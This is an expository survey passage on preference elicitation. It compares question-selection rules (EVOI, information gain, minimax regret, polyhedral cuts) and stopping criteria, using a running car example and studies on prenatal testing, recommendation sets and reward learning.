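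Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues use information gain for this reason in *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026). They model a decision maker who might put cost first in some circumstances and safety first in others. Their program chooses comparisons using a weighted sum of two information gains, one about which set of priorities lies behind an answer and one about the exact weights within a set. It did better than existing methods on artificial problems and a chemical design problem. But this result is mainly evidence for allowing several sets of priorities, since the existing methods assumed a single utility function.

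If the agent's answers are always accurate, information gain also avoids the scale problem described earlier, because it depends only on how each candidate agent would answer. EVOI still has this problem because it averages utilities across candidates.

For a single known decision, though, these advantages don't outweigh the basic problem that an adviser can gain a whole bit of information without improving the recommendation.

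### The prenatal testing program

Chajewska and colleagues built a program that uses EVOI to choose its questions. It starts with a distribution estimated from earlier patients and repeats four steps:

1. Replace each uncertain utility with its mean, and find the best strategy. A strategy specifies which test to have, if any, and what to do after each possible result.
2. Estimate the expected loss of that strategy. If the loss is below a chosen threshold, recommend the strategy and stop.
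3. Otherwise, find the outcome s and probability p for which a standard gamble has the highest EVOI, and put that gamble to the patient.
4. Update the distribution using her answer, and return to step 1.

This program needs only enough precision about the patient's utilities to choose a strategy, so it can ask about a miscarriage, then about an affected birth, and never return to either. An ordinary interviewer stays with one outcome until the patient is indifferent.

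The third step looks impossible to carry out exactly, since p can be any number between 0 and 1. Chajewska and colleagues proved that the program needs to check only values of p at which two strategies tie. If the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the expected utility of a strategy is a straight-line function of any one of them:

EU(d) = P(s | d) · u(s) + a constant,

where the constant comes from the mean utilities of the other outcomes. The lines for two strategies can therefore cross at most once.

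The car example shows why the crossings matter. If we plot the cars' utilities against w, B and C cross at 0.4, A and B at 0.5, and A and C at 0.6. Suppose the adviser asks whether w is above 0.6. If the answer is yes, they recommend A, which is worth 0.8 on average. If it is no, w averages 0.3, so they recommend B, which is worth 0.7 on average. The expected utility is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.74. But agents with w between 0.5 and 0.6 get B when they would prefer A. Asking whether w is above 0.5, where A and B tie, gives these agents A instead and raises the expected utility to 0.75.

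The same argument works for any dividing line. If the adviser would recommend one strategy above the line and another below it, moving the line to the point where the two tie never makes the question less valuable. The adviser can also ignore a tie unless the tied strategies are the ones they would recommend after the two possible answers. This rules out 0.4 and 0.6 in the car example, leaving only 0.5. If m strategies are each best for some value of the utility being asked about, the program has to check at most 2m − 1 points. For 18 strategies that is 35 points, compared with 153 pairs that might tie.

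The utilities of different outcomes are often related, so an answer about one changes the means of others. With a Gaussian distribution these changes are also linear, and the argument still holds. It fails for a mixture of Gaussians, or once earlier answers have cut off part of the distribution. In these cases the program approximates the distribution with a single Gaussian to choose its question, but estimates the expected loss from the accurate distribution. The approximation might lead to a less useful question, but it doesn't affect the estimate that determines when the program stops.

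Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on the recorded utility functions of 51 pregnant women, using the decision model with 108 outcomes. They divided the women into five groups, estimated the prior from four groups, and tested the program on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test group once. They also ran the test separately for each maternal age, because age changes the risks. The ranges below show how the averages varied with age.

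| Threshold for expected loss | Average number of questions | Most questions | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 16 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Tighter (0.02) | 5.9–9.0 | 16 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

The program asked fewer than ten questions on average, far fewer than a full interview would. The team's earlier method, which sorted women into clusters, needed many more questions than the program did with the looser threshold, for a similar average loss. The program's questions were also fairly easy, because most used probabilities well away from the woman's point of indifference. The average distance was 0.41 in the first question and still 0.13 in the third.

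The worst losses are more troubling. A loss of 0.28 is more than a quarter of the difference in utility between a healthy baby and the woman's own death. Even with the tighter threshold, one woman's loss was more than four times the threshold. The threshold limits only the average loss, so a woman with unusual values can lose much more. The program usually overestimated the average loss, so it tended to ask too many questions rather than too few.

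The test was also small and in some ways favoured the program. The answers came from recorded utilities, so no simulated patient got tired or contradicted herself. But with so few women, the researchers had to use a simple prior that treated the utilities as unrelated. A larger database might have let the program learn more from each answer.

### Recommending and asking at the same time

A shop's website often shows a customer several products at once. She might buy one, and her choice also gives the shop information about what she wants. The shop seems to face a trade-off, because the products most likely to please her might not be the ones that would give the shop the most information.

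Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that under quite general conditions there is no such trade-off. A recommendation set is a group of options from which the agent takes her favourite. If she always identifies her favourite correctly, the value of a set S is

E[max over x in S of u(x)].

For the cars, the pair A and B has a value of 0.75, because every agent gets the larger of w and 1 − w. Pairing C with either A or B gives a value of 0.68. So the best pair leaves out C, even though C is the best car to recommend alone. An adviser who showed the two cars with the highest average utilities would choose the wrong pair.

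The adviser can also use a set of options as a question, by asking the agent which one she prefers and then recommending any item for sale. Viappiani and Boutilier showed that the best set of a given size to recommend is also the best choice question of that size.

We can see why by starting with a different question, "do you prefer A or C?" An agent who says A should get A, and one who says C should get B, as we saw with the dividing line at 0.6. This question leads to an expected utility of 0.74. Now suppose the adviser instead shows every agent both A and B and lets her choose. She can't do worse than when the adviser picked one of these two cars for her, and the expected utility rises to 0.75. Asking which of A and B she prefers before making a recommendation is at least as good as letting her choose, since the adviser can always recommend the car she names.

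So for any question about two options, there is a pair that is at least as valuable to recommend as the question is to ask, and asking about that pair is at least as valuable as recommending it. No pair therefore makes a better question than the best pair to recommend. The same reasoning applies to larger sets. For example, asking which of all three cars the agent likes best has an EVOI of 0.16, the maximum possible.

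The same argument applies to any question with two possible answers, including a standard gamble. The adviser could replace the question with a choice between the two actions they would recommend after those answers. If answers are always accurate, no yes-or-no question can have a higher EVOI than the best comparison between two available options. This is useful for shops, because customers may find it easier to compare real products than imaginary ones. It is less useful in medicine, because a woman choosing directly between two testing strategies would have to combine all the risks with her values herself, which is the task she wanted help with.

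A set of options can be a good question without being a good set to recommend. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, describe a shop with four laptops, where half the customers care only about processor speed and half only about battery life. Two laptops are moderate, scoring 0.5 on one feature and 0.6 on the other. The other two are extreme, scoring 1 on one feature and 0.05 on the other. The moderate laptops have a higher average utility, at 0.55 each compared with 0.525. But a customer who is recommended a pair can choose the better laptop for them, which gives a utility of 0.6 from the moderate pair and 1 from the extreme pair. The two pairs are equally good questions, because the customer's choice from either pair reveals which feature they care about.

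Their result also saves a lot of computation. A program can find the value of a recommendation set by averaging the utility of each candidate agent's favourite item in it, without updating the distribution or searching the whole catalogue again. It can also build a good set by adding one item at a time, since each new item adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. This can miss the best set, as in the laptop example, where it starts with a moderate laptop and ends with a pair worth 0.8. Alternatively, the program can start with any set, work out what the adviser would recommend after each choice, and use those recommendations as the next set. Starting from A and C, this gives A and B, and then the set stops changing.

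The result still holds if the agent mistakenly picks each inferior option with the same small probability, provided that the adviser may also use smaller sets. A more common assumption is the logistic model, in which mistakes are more likely between options that are close in utility. Under this model, the best pair to recommend may be a slightly worse question than the best one, but Viappiani and Boutilier prove a limit on the shortfall. If an agent picks the worse of two options about 27% of the time when they differ by 0.1, the limit is about 0.028. With ten times as much noise, it rises to 0.28, which is too large to be reassuring. In a five-product example with that much noise, the actual shortfall was only 0.015, but five of the ten possible pairs had no value as questions.

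### Searching for designs by comparison

The same idea helps when there are too many options to list. An animator might look for the settings that make a computer-generated fire look most realistic, using only a viewer's judgments of which of two fires looks better. Preferential Bayesian optimization handles problems like this. It usually represents uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over utility functions in which similar designs tend to have similar utilities. Calculating EVOI directly is slow here because the program has to search the entire design space after each possible answer to each question it considers.

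Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, propose choosing the q designs that maximise

qEUBO(x₁, …, x_q) = E[max{f(x₁), …, f(x_q)}],

where f is the unknown utility function. This is the value of a recommendation set, now applied to a continuous space. They prove that it leads to a question with the highest EVOI when answers are accurate, and that the shortfall is limited when errors follow the logistic model.

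Many earlier programs chose designs by their expected improvement over the best design found so far. This works well when a program can measure each design's quality directly, since measuring the current best again would achieve little. But a program that learns from comparisons often needs to ask whether a new design beats the current best. If it already has an accurate estimate of the current best design's utility, including that design in a question adds nothing to the expected improvement. The program may then keep comparing new designs with each other without learning whether any of them beats the current best. Astudillo and colleagues give an example where the resulting loss never falls to zero. They also prove that with qEUBO the expected loss approaches zero when each question compares a pair from a finite set of designs and some technical conditions hold.

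The qEUBO paper tested its method on three artificial problems and three based on real data: car design, preferences among 100 kinds of sushi, and an animated fire. Simulated people who sometimes made mistakes gave all the answers. With two options per question, qEUBO did best on every problem except car design. Asking about four options at a time helped considerably, while going from four to six helped less.

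MPES, one of the methods qEUBO beat, chooses the question with the highest information gain about which design is best. This goal is narrower than learning the whole utility function, but MPES still performed worse. It also took 13 to 25 seconds to choose each question, compared with 7 to 12 for qEUBO, because information gain about the best design is hard to calculate. Information gain is therefore not always the faster option. MPES also relies on approximations that can reduce its performance, so the experiment doesn't show how well exact information gain would have done.

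### Asking what separates the best policies

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, by trying to collect as much reward as possible. If nobody can write down a suitable reward function, the program can ask an expert to score particular situations or compare examples of behaviour. Trying to learn the reward everywhere would waste many of these questions, because a good policy may never encounter most situations.

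*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and Tschiatschek, 2021) describes a method that keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and identifies the policies that could plausibly be best. It then asks the question expected to give the most information about the difference in total reward between those policies. For example, if every plausible policy sends a robot through the same doorway once, the reward for passing through it cancels out of the comparison, so there is no reason to ask about it. The paper found that this method gave similar or better results than earlier methods with significantly fewer questions. It also works with different types of question, while many earlier methods were designed for one.

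This is a compromise between information gain and EVOI. It ignores uncertainty that affects all the best policies equally, but it still counts information about the size of a difference, even when the answer couldn't change which policy is best. In the car example, the difference between A and B is 2w − 1, so anything the adviser learns about w is also information about this difference. The answer to "Is w more than 0.25 away from 0.5?" would count as a full bit, although it can't change the recommendation. The method should help most when there are many unknown rewards and only a few of them distinguish the best policies.

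### Questions with different costs

All these rules treat questions as equally hard to answer, but some take more effort. Choosing between two designs is fairly easy. Saying how much cheaper one would have to be to seem as good as the other is harder, but the answer reveals much more about the person's priorities. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) describes a program that chooses between the two types of question by dividing the expected benefit of each by the effort it takes to answer. The program can also spend its budget on testing another design instead.

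In simulations, 80% of the program's questions on an easy problem were simple comparisons. On a harder one, the share of more detailed questions rose to 35%. On the hard problems, its final recommendations had about 25% less regret than those of the methods Burnat compared it with. The detailed questions may take little extra effort in practice. Burnat cites a study of 83 roofing professionals in which they took about 15% more time and effort than comparisons.

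But the program measures the benefit of a question by information gain, and the benefit of testing a design by the expected improvement in utility. Burnat argues that both are proxies for reducing regret. They still have different units. Measuring information in nats (using natural logarithms) instead of bits would reduce every question's score by about 30% without changing the score of a test, which could make the program test a design instead of asking a question.

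Using information gain can also make detailed questions look too attractive. Suppose the agent in the car example could answer a detailed question that revealed w exactly, for 15% more effort than choosing between A and B. The detailed question would have an EVOI of 0.16 and the simple comparison 0.15, so the simple comparison would be worth more per unit of effort. Burnat's program sorts numerical answers into 15 ranges to avoid exaggerating the information in them. If these ranges were equally likely, the detailed answer would provide 3.9 bits and the simple one only 1, so information gain would favor the detailed question even at three times the effort. Preferring the detailed question might be reasonable if the agent will be choosing cars for years, but for a single purchase the extra 2.9 bits would improve the recommendation by only 0.01.

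## Asking questions that lower the worst-case regret

An adviser needs a prior to calculate how much a question is worth on average. Without one, the adviser can choose questions to try to lower minimax regret, the lowest maximum regret of any available option. In the procedure Boutilier and colleagues describe, the adviser finds the option with the lowest maximum regret and recommends it if that regret is below a chosen tolerance. Otherwise the adviser asks a question, removes every utility function that the answer rules out, and starts again. Minimax regret never rises, because answers can only shrink the set of feasible utility functions.

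In the car example, C initially has the lowest maximum regret, 0.4. Suppose the adviser asks whether the agent prefers A or B, and she says A. Then w is at least 0.5, and A can fall short of the best car by at most 0.1, which happens when w = 0.5 and C is worth 0.6. The adviser should now recommend A instead of C, which lowers the maximum regret from 0.4 to 0.1. An adviser with a tolerance of 0.15 would stop asking questions there.

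### Halving the largest gap

Suppose the adviser has a lower and an upper bound on each unknown number in an additive or generalized additive utility function. The simplest strategy that Boutilier and colleagues consider, "halve largest gap", is to pick the number with the widest gap between its bounds and ask whether it lies above the midpoint, since either answer halves the gap.

This strategy comes with a guarantee that minimax regret is at most m, the total uncertainty, which is the sum of the largest gaps in each term of the utility function. To see why, consider the option with the highest upper bound on its utility. No other option can be worth more than that bound, and this option can fall short of it by at most m. Its maximum regret is therefore at most m, so minimax regret is too.

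If there are n unknown numbers and their gaps start out equal, n questions halve all the gaps and therefore halve m. Boutilier and colleagues conclude that minimax regret is no greater than ε after

n log₂(m/ε)

questions. With 150 unknown numbers, cutting the limit to an eighth of m could take 450 questions. Some problems really are this slow, such as one where the utility function is a simple sum, all the gaps are equal and every combination of attributes is for sale.

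But halving a gap doesn't always reduce the lowest maximum regret. After the agent says she prefers A to B, an adviser using this strategy would ask whether w is above 0.75. If she says no, w lies between 0.5 and 0.75, and the lowest maximum regret is still 0.1.

### Asking about the recommendation and its strongest rival

The "current solution" strategy compares the option the adviser would recommend now with the rival that could beat it by the most. The adviser picks the number with the widest gap between its bounds from those that determine the two options' utilities, and asks whether it lies above the midpoint. The regret between the two options falls if the answer raises the lower bound on the recommended option or lowers the upper bound on the rival. The opposite answers leave it unchanged, so a given question may not reduce the regret.

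Boutilier and colleagues also suggest a simpler version, in which the adviser asks the agent to compare the recommended option with its strongest rival. In the car example, after the agent has chosen A over B, the recommendation is A and its strongest rival is C. Her choice between them shows whether w is above 0.6, and either answer reduces the maximum regret to zero.

Under the same rule, the adviser would start by comparing C with A, which ties with B as C's strongest rival. If the agent prefers A, the adviser can recommend it with no regret after one question. If she prefers C, w could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and the adviser's best recommendation is B, with a maximum regret of 0.2. Comparing A with B first guarantees a maximum regret of 0.1 after one question, but always requires a second question to reduce it to zero. The better first question therefore depends on how much regret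 the adviser will tolerate.

To use this strategy, the adviser has to find the recommendation and its strongest rival after every answer. Checking every pair would be hopeless with billions of options, so Boutilier and colleagues add one rival at a time:

1. Start a list of rivals with any one option.
2. Find the option with the lowest maximum regret against the rivals on the list. The true minimax regret can't be lower than this figure, because leaving out rivals can only make an option look better.
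3. Search all the options for the rival that could beat this option by the most. If the resulting regret is no higher than the figure from step 2, stop. Otherwise add that rival to the list and return to step 2.

Suppose the list starts with A. A has no regret against itself, so step 2 selects it. The search then finds that B could beat A by 1, so B joins the list. C has the lowest maximum regret against A and B, at 0.4. No other car could beat C by more than that, so the procedure ends.

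The list usually stays short. In a car-rental problem with about 62 billion possible configurations, the program needed 63 rivals and took 15 seconds. In a real-estate problem with 48 million possible houses, it needed seven rivals and half a second. The program can also stop early, because step 2 gives a lower limit on minimax regret and step 3 gives an upper limit.

### What happened in simulations

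Boutilier and colleagues tested these strategies on simulated customers, whose utilities they drew at random from within the initial bounds. They averaged the results over 45 trials for each problem and measured minimax regret as a percentage of the highest achievable utility.

The car-rental problem had 150 unknown numbers in these tests. With the current-solution strategy, minimax regret fell from 18% to under 2% after 80 questions, and to almost zero after 160. In the real-estate problem, it fell from 40% to under 5% after about 120 questions. These percentages are upper limits on a customer's possible loss, so the actual losses may have been much smaller. Few people would answer 80 questions to rent a car, but Boutilier and colleagues chose unusually large problems to test the computation, and argue that this many questions is reasonable when the stakes are high.

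Halving the largest gap did much worse, despite its guarantee, mainly because it ignores which options exist. In the car-rental problem, an adviser using this strategy might ask how much the customer would like a luxury sedan with a four-cylinder engine, even though no such car was available. A variant that limited questions to the feasible option with the most uncertain utility did significantly better on this problem.

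The guarantee must also hold for problems in which every number matters. In the car-rental problem, 80 questions covered at most 80 of the 150 numbers but brought the regret below 2%. A strategy that spreads its questions evenly has the better guarantee for the hardest problems, but it asks unnecessary questions on easier ones.

The current-solution strategy took 83 seconds to compute each question in car rental, but limiting the calculation to five seconds barely changed how quickly regret fell. A faster strategy, which asks about the options with the highest upper and lower bounds, did nearly as well and took a tenth of a second. On smaller problems, all three came close to a method that needs much more computation because it works out the effect of both answers to every midpoint question before choosing one.

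All the simulated customers answered without error. If a real customer made a mistake, it would never show up as a contradiction, because each question uses a midpoint strictly between the current bounds, so either answer is consistent with the earlier ones. The program would go on reporting a guarantee that no longer held.

### Questions that people can answer

Comparing two complete cars can mean weighing 26 attributes at once, and most people struggle with more than five or six. Braziunas and Boutilier therefore adapted the current-solution strategy to ask about small groups of attributes. Their program estimates how much each answer could reduce the regret between the recommendation and its rival, so a wide gap matters little in a group with little weight.

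In the car-rental simulation, minimax regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, although the model had 378 unknown numbers. Simple comparisons between partial descriptions worked well for about the first ten questions, and after that standard gambles did better. Regret reached zero only when the program could also ask about complete cars to settle the weights. A shop could therefore start with easy questions and save the hard ones for customers who want a very strict guarantee.

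Comparing options directly is even harder when each one is a plan involving chance and later decisions, as in medical treatment. Benabbou and Perny avoid these comparisons in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* by using standard gambles about single outcomes. Their program starts with the last decisions in the plan and works backwards, asking questions at each decision until the regret there is small enough. If the overall tolerance is δ and no path through the plan contains more than η decisions, the limit at each decision is δ/η. For example, with a tolerance of 0.06 and at most three decisions on a path, the program reduces the regret at each decision to 0.02 or less, so the losses add up to at most 0.06.

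Braziunas and Boutilier (2010), in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, studied 40 people using such a method in a program that helps students find rental accommodation. The program keeps an incomplete generalized additive utility function for each user and recommends the home with the lowest maximum regret. The study examined how well the program finds optimal or nearly optimal homes, and whether users understand and accept minimax regret as a basis for recommendations.

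Studies like this are harder to interpret than simulations because nobody knows a real user's true utility function. Researchers have to check the recommendation against another judgment by the same person, which may also be mistaken. A sample of 40 is also too small to reveal much about rare failures, which minimax regret is supposed to prevent. If one user in twenty received very bad advice, a study of this size would have a 13% chance of including none of them.

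### Polyhedral methods in market research

Market researchers often want to know how much customers value each feature of a product before a company decides which products to sell. In conjoint analysis, they estimate these values from customers' choices between products. A polyhedral method works with the feasible set of weights a customer might place on the features. This set is a flat-sided region (a polyhedron), and each choice between two products cuts it with a plane.

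The standard version, which Olivier Toubia and colleagues developed in the early 2000s, looks for two products whose dividing plane passes through the middle of the region and across its longest direction, so the answer removes about half of the region. Boutilier and colleagues note that halving the largest gap is a special case in which the region is always a box. They argue that polyhedral methods alone would have the same weakness in their problems, since they would ask about products that cannot exist. But a firm still designing its product has no fixed list of options to compare, so it has more reason to reduce uncertainty everywhere.

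Removing half of a region doesn't necessarily make it shorter. If we keep cutting a sheet of paper lengthwise, the strips get thinner but stay as long as the original sheet. Similarly, a polyhedral method may make several nearly parallel cuts and leave some combinations of weights almost as uncertain as before. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, note that the standard method works very well in practice but has no proof that it always converges on the customer's true weights.

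They propose making the cuts in rounds. With N attributes whose weights add up to 1, there are N − 1 free weights, and each round consists of N − 1 cuts at right angles to each other. All the cuts pass through the centre of the smallest ball that contains the region. Wei and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the limit on the ball's radius by

√(1 − 1/(N − 1)),

so the region eventually shrinks to a single point.

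This settles the theoretical question for the new method, but the limit is loose, and the proof assumes that customers never make mistakes. With 11 attributes, a round takes ten questions and reduces the radius by about 5%, so halving the largest possible error could take 140 questions. In simulations with linear utility functions, the new method converged about as well as the standard one.

Wei and colleagues extend the method to curved utility functions of a single quantity, such as money, by approximating the curve with straight segments. Zhang and colleagues had already adapted polyhedral cuts in a similar way in 2025, but Wei and colleagues' method was more robust in a numerical comparison. In an application to wireless headsets, Wei and colleagues use the remaining uncertainty to set cautious prices for individual customers. Because the firm uses a customer's answers to decide how much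 to charge them, it matters whose regret a method is meant to limit.

### Planning several questions together

An adviser who looks only one question ahead can get stuck. Wang and Boutilier consider choosing the question whose less helpful answer would lower minimax regret the most (*Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*). Sometimes every question has an answer that wouldn't lower it at all, so the adviser can't use this rule to choose between them.

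Suppose that the utilities of A and B were unrelated, each anywhere between 0 and 1, while C was still worth 0.6. C would have the lowest maximum regret, at 0.4, because A or B might be worth 1. If the adviser asked about A and learned that it was worth little, the maximum regret would stay at 0.4, because B could still be worth 1. A question about B might fail in the same way. An adviser who asked only questions guaranteed to lower the maximum regret would therefore stop asking.

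Wang and Boutilier got better results by averaging the improvement over the possible answers, weighted by each answer's probability. Their method uses these probabilities only to choose questions, so if they are wrong, the adviser may ask more questions than necessary, but the limit on regret still holds.

Another solution is to plan several questions together. In the same example, the adviser could ask whether A is worth more than 0.8 and ask the same about B. If either answer is yes, the adviser can recommend that car with a maximum regret of 0.2. If both answers are no, C also has a maximum regret of 0.2. So the two questions together are certain to halve the maximum regret, although neither is certain to lower it alone.

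In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) plan comparisons this way. In one version of their method, they choose all the questions in advance so that the recommendation made after the agent answers has the best worst-case result. In another, they choose questions as the answers arrive, using a cautious approximation to keep the planning manageable. The adviser can either maximize worst-case utility or minimize worst-case regret. On artificial data, the methods beat earlier ones on both measures, and on how low the recommended option might fall in the agent's own ranking.

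Vayanos and colleagues apply their method to housing allocation. They use historical data to generate policies that differ in fairness, efficiency and interpretability, and ask the agency how it values these attributes. A worst-case guarantee suits this decision because there is unlikely to be data on similar agencies from which to estimate a prior. But regret is measured by the agency's values, so a policy with no regret for the agency could still be a bad one for the people who need housing.

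*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) describes a test of the method on people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants compared policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients to treat first. The program allowed for some inconsistency in their answers and looked for the policy with the highest worst-case utility (the maximin rule).

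The program also modeled each person's utility as a weighted sum of a policy's attributes, which may be too simple for moral choices. Someone might want to give younger patients priority only as long as this caused few extra deaths, and no fixed set of weights can represent that view. Then the feasible set wouldn't contain the person's true utility function even if they answered every question correctly, and the guarantee might fail.

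## Deciding when further questions are not worth their cost

The prenatal testing program stops asking questions when expected loss falls below a threshold, and the car-rental program stops when maximum regret falls below one. Neither method determines the right threshold, which depends on how burdensome another question would be and how much it could still improve the advice.

### What a question costs

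Boutilier gives each question q a cost c(q), which can cover the mental effort of answering, the time it takes and the computing needed to process the answer. Chajewska and colleagues note that a second question in a row about the same outcome takes less effort than coming back to that outcome later. The cost also includes money if a clinic has to pay an interviewer. Delay can be worse than the effort or the expense, because a woman who spends weeks being interviewed might miss the period when she could have chorionic villus sampling (CVS).

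Answers also reveal private information. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies software assistants that book travel and shop for the same user over many tasks. Its model has separate penalties for the effort of being asked and the risk of disclosing the answer. The first penalty applies even if the user refuses to answer.

The adviser can compare these costs with the benefit of an answer only if both are on the same scale. In *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2026) makes this a condition for subtracting the cost of gathering information from the quality of the final decision. In terms of standard gambles, a question costs 0.01 if the agent would exchange a 1% chance of the best outcome for a 1% chance of the worst to avoid answering it.

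This makes the burden of most questions look very small. If the gap between the best and worst cars is worth £10,000 to a buyer, then 0.01 is £100, which is more than most people would pay to skip a question. In the prenatal model, the worst outcome is the woman's death, and hardly anyone would accept a 1% chance of dying to avoid a few minutes of interview. Even the program's tighter threshold of 0.02 is hard to defend as a measure of what her time is worth. It makes more sense as an allowance for fatigue and for answers too imprecise to support a finer distinction.

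### Rules for stopping

An adviser can stop after a fixed number of questions, when expected loss or maximum regret falls within a set tolerance, or when the next question is worth less than the burden of asking it. Suppose the adviser in the car example first asks the agent to choose between A and B, and then, if necessary, between her choice and C.

| Rule | Setting | Questions | Reason for stopping |
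|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 2 questions | 2 | The budget is used up |
| Expected loss | At most 0.02 | 1 | It falls from 0.16 to 0.01 |
| Maximum regret | At most 0.05 | 2 | It falls from 0.4 to 0.1, then to 0 |
| Value against cost | 0.02 per question | 1 | The second question is worth only 0.01 |

A fixed budget lets the agent know in advance how long the interview will take, but it asks everyone the same number of questions, even people whose first answer was enough. The other rules adapt the number of questions to the agent. Stopping when regret falls below a tolerance often takes more questions than stopping when expected loss does, because the regret rule also protects against unlikely utility functions.

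When to stop also depends on what the adviser wants to be sure of. Finding out which of two nearly tied options is better may take many questions for little benefit. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, therefore recommend setting a tolerance for how much worse the chosen option may be than the best one. Their program asks how many times better one option is than another. It stops when there is at most a 10% chance that its leading option is more than 5% worse than the best one, or when it reaches a cap on the number of questions.

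In simulations with 11 and 15 options, this rule saved 11% to 36% of the questions the program could ask after an initial set. Between 28% and 70% of the runs met the criterion and the rest reached the cap, so the program reports why it stopped. Of the runs that met the criterion, at most 9.5% had a loss above 5%, close to the intended limit of 10%. That figure rose to about 17% when answers were very noisy and the program started with a more optimistic assumption about noise. The adaptive rule was at best slightly more accurate than a fixed budget with at least as many questions on average, so its main advantage is that nobody has to guess the right budget beforehand.

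Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also tried a guarantee that didn't rely on probabilities. An option that had beaten every other in direct comparisons would usually have stayed on top if the program had asked about all the remaining pairs, but with 11 or more options, they could use the guarantee to confirm this in at most 0.2% of cases.

To compare a question's value with its cost, we subtract the cost from the value. Burnat divides the value by the cost instead, which can favour a different question. The choice between A and B was worth more per unit of effort than a detailed question that reveals w exactly for 15% more effort. But if their costs are 0.02 and 0.023, the detailed question has the higher net value, at 0.16 − 0.023 = 0.137 against 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13. Tuisov points out that the ratio is a useful rule of thumb but isn't optimal in general.

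### A limit on what questions can be worth

The expected loss of the best recommendation available now is also the value of perfect information (VPI), the expected gain from having a clairvoyant reveal the agent's utility function u:

VPI = E[max over d of EU(d, u)] − max over d of E[EU(d, u)].

No plan of questions can improve the decision by more than the expected loss, and every plan includes at least one question. So if the expected loss is less than the cost of every available question, no plan is worth its cost. In the car example, the expected loss after the first answer is 0.01, so an adviser whose questions cost 0.02 each can stop without considering further questions.

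Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, study how long a program should simulate its options before acting. The same mathematics applies to questions. They prove that if each step costs c, the best plan takes at most VPI/c steps on average. For the cars, with questions costing 0.02, the limit is 0.16/0.02 = 8 questions on average. This limit is loose, since we just saw that the adviser should stop after one answer to "A or B?".

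It also holds only on average. Suppose one option is worth 0.5, another is worth either 1/3 or 2/3, and each of the agent's answers points to the right value with probability 2/3. Two opposing answers cancel out and leave the adviser where they started. If asking was worthwhile then, it still is, however many questions the adviser has already asked. So in a few interviews, the questions will cost more in total than the decision could have been worth, even though the adviser was right to continue at every step.

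### Planning a sequence of questions

Even when the expected loss exceeds the cost of a question, the adviser has to consider what they would do after each answer to know whether asking is worthwhile. Boutilier does this by treating elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of making a series of decisions with incomplete information.

The hidden part is the agent's utility function, which stays the same throughout. The adviser has a probability distribution b over the possible functions. Asking question q costs c(q) and changes only this distribution, from b to b_r when the answer is r. Making a recommendation d ends the process and yields its average utility, EU(d, b). The best result the adviser can expect from b is then

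V(b) = max{ max over d of EU(d, b), max over q of [ −c(q) + γ Σ P(r) V(b_r) ] }.

This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation in terms of the values of the situations that might follow. The first part is the value of stopping now, and the second is the value of asking the best question and then continuing optimally. The discount factor γ can make later rewards count for less, but we can set it to 1 here.

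A myopic adviser replaces V(b_r) with the value of stopping after the next answer. In the car example, it starts with "A or B?", which has the highest EVOI of any two-car comparison. Suppose each question costs 0.01. After the answer, another question would add only as much value as it costs, so this adviser ends up with 0.75 − 0.01 = 0.74. Starting with "A or C?" is better, although its EVOI is only 0.14. Four agents in ten say A, which is then known to be their best car, and the adviser asks the others to choose between B and C. This takes 1.6 questions on average and always finds the best car, for a net result of 0.76 − 0.016 = 0.744.

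### When no single question is worth asking

The difference there is tiny, but Boutilier gives an example where a myopic adviser misses almost all the possible gain. Six outcomes are arranged in a circle, and the user likes two neighbouring ones, with each of the six possible pairs equally likely. A liked outcome has a utility between 0.9 and 1, averaging 0.95, and a disliked one has a utility between 0 and 0.1, averaging 0.05. The adviser can choose any neighbouring pair, which gives an even chance of each outcome in it, or a safe option worth between 0.7 and 0.8, averaging 0.75.

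If the adviser picks a pair without asking anything, both outcomes are liked with probability 1/6, one is liked with probability 2/6 and neither is liked with probability 3/6. The average utility is

1/6 × 0.95 + 2/6 × 0.5 + 3/6 × 0.05 = 0.35,

so the adviser should recommend the safe option. Now suppose they ask about one outcome and learn that the user likes it. Two pairs remain possible. Choosing one of them gives 0.95 if it is the right pair and 0.5 if it isn't, which averages 0.725 and still falls short of 0.75. If the user dislikes the outcome, four pairs remain and the best of them averages only 0.5. Neither answer changes the recommendation, so every question has an EVOI of zero and a myopic adviser never asks one.

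But a short series of questions can identify the right pair, which is worth 0.95. The adviser could start with outcome 6. If the user likes it, asking about outcome 5 settles the matter. If not, asking about outcome 4 reduces the four remaining pairs to two, and a third question decides between them. If the answers are free of errors, the average number of questions is

1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 3 = 2⅔.

The gain over the safe option is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20, so the plan is worthwhile if each question costs less than 0.20 ÷ 2⅔ = 0.075. If a question costs between 0.075 and 0.20, no series of such questions is worth asking, even though the expected loss exceeds the cost of one question.

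Boutilier ran this example with a cost of 0.02 per question and a 3% chance of error in each answer. His method asked a series of questions, while the myopic strategy recommended the safe option at once. A patient could be in a similar position if an unusual treatment would suit her only when she had both of two particular preferences.

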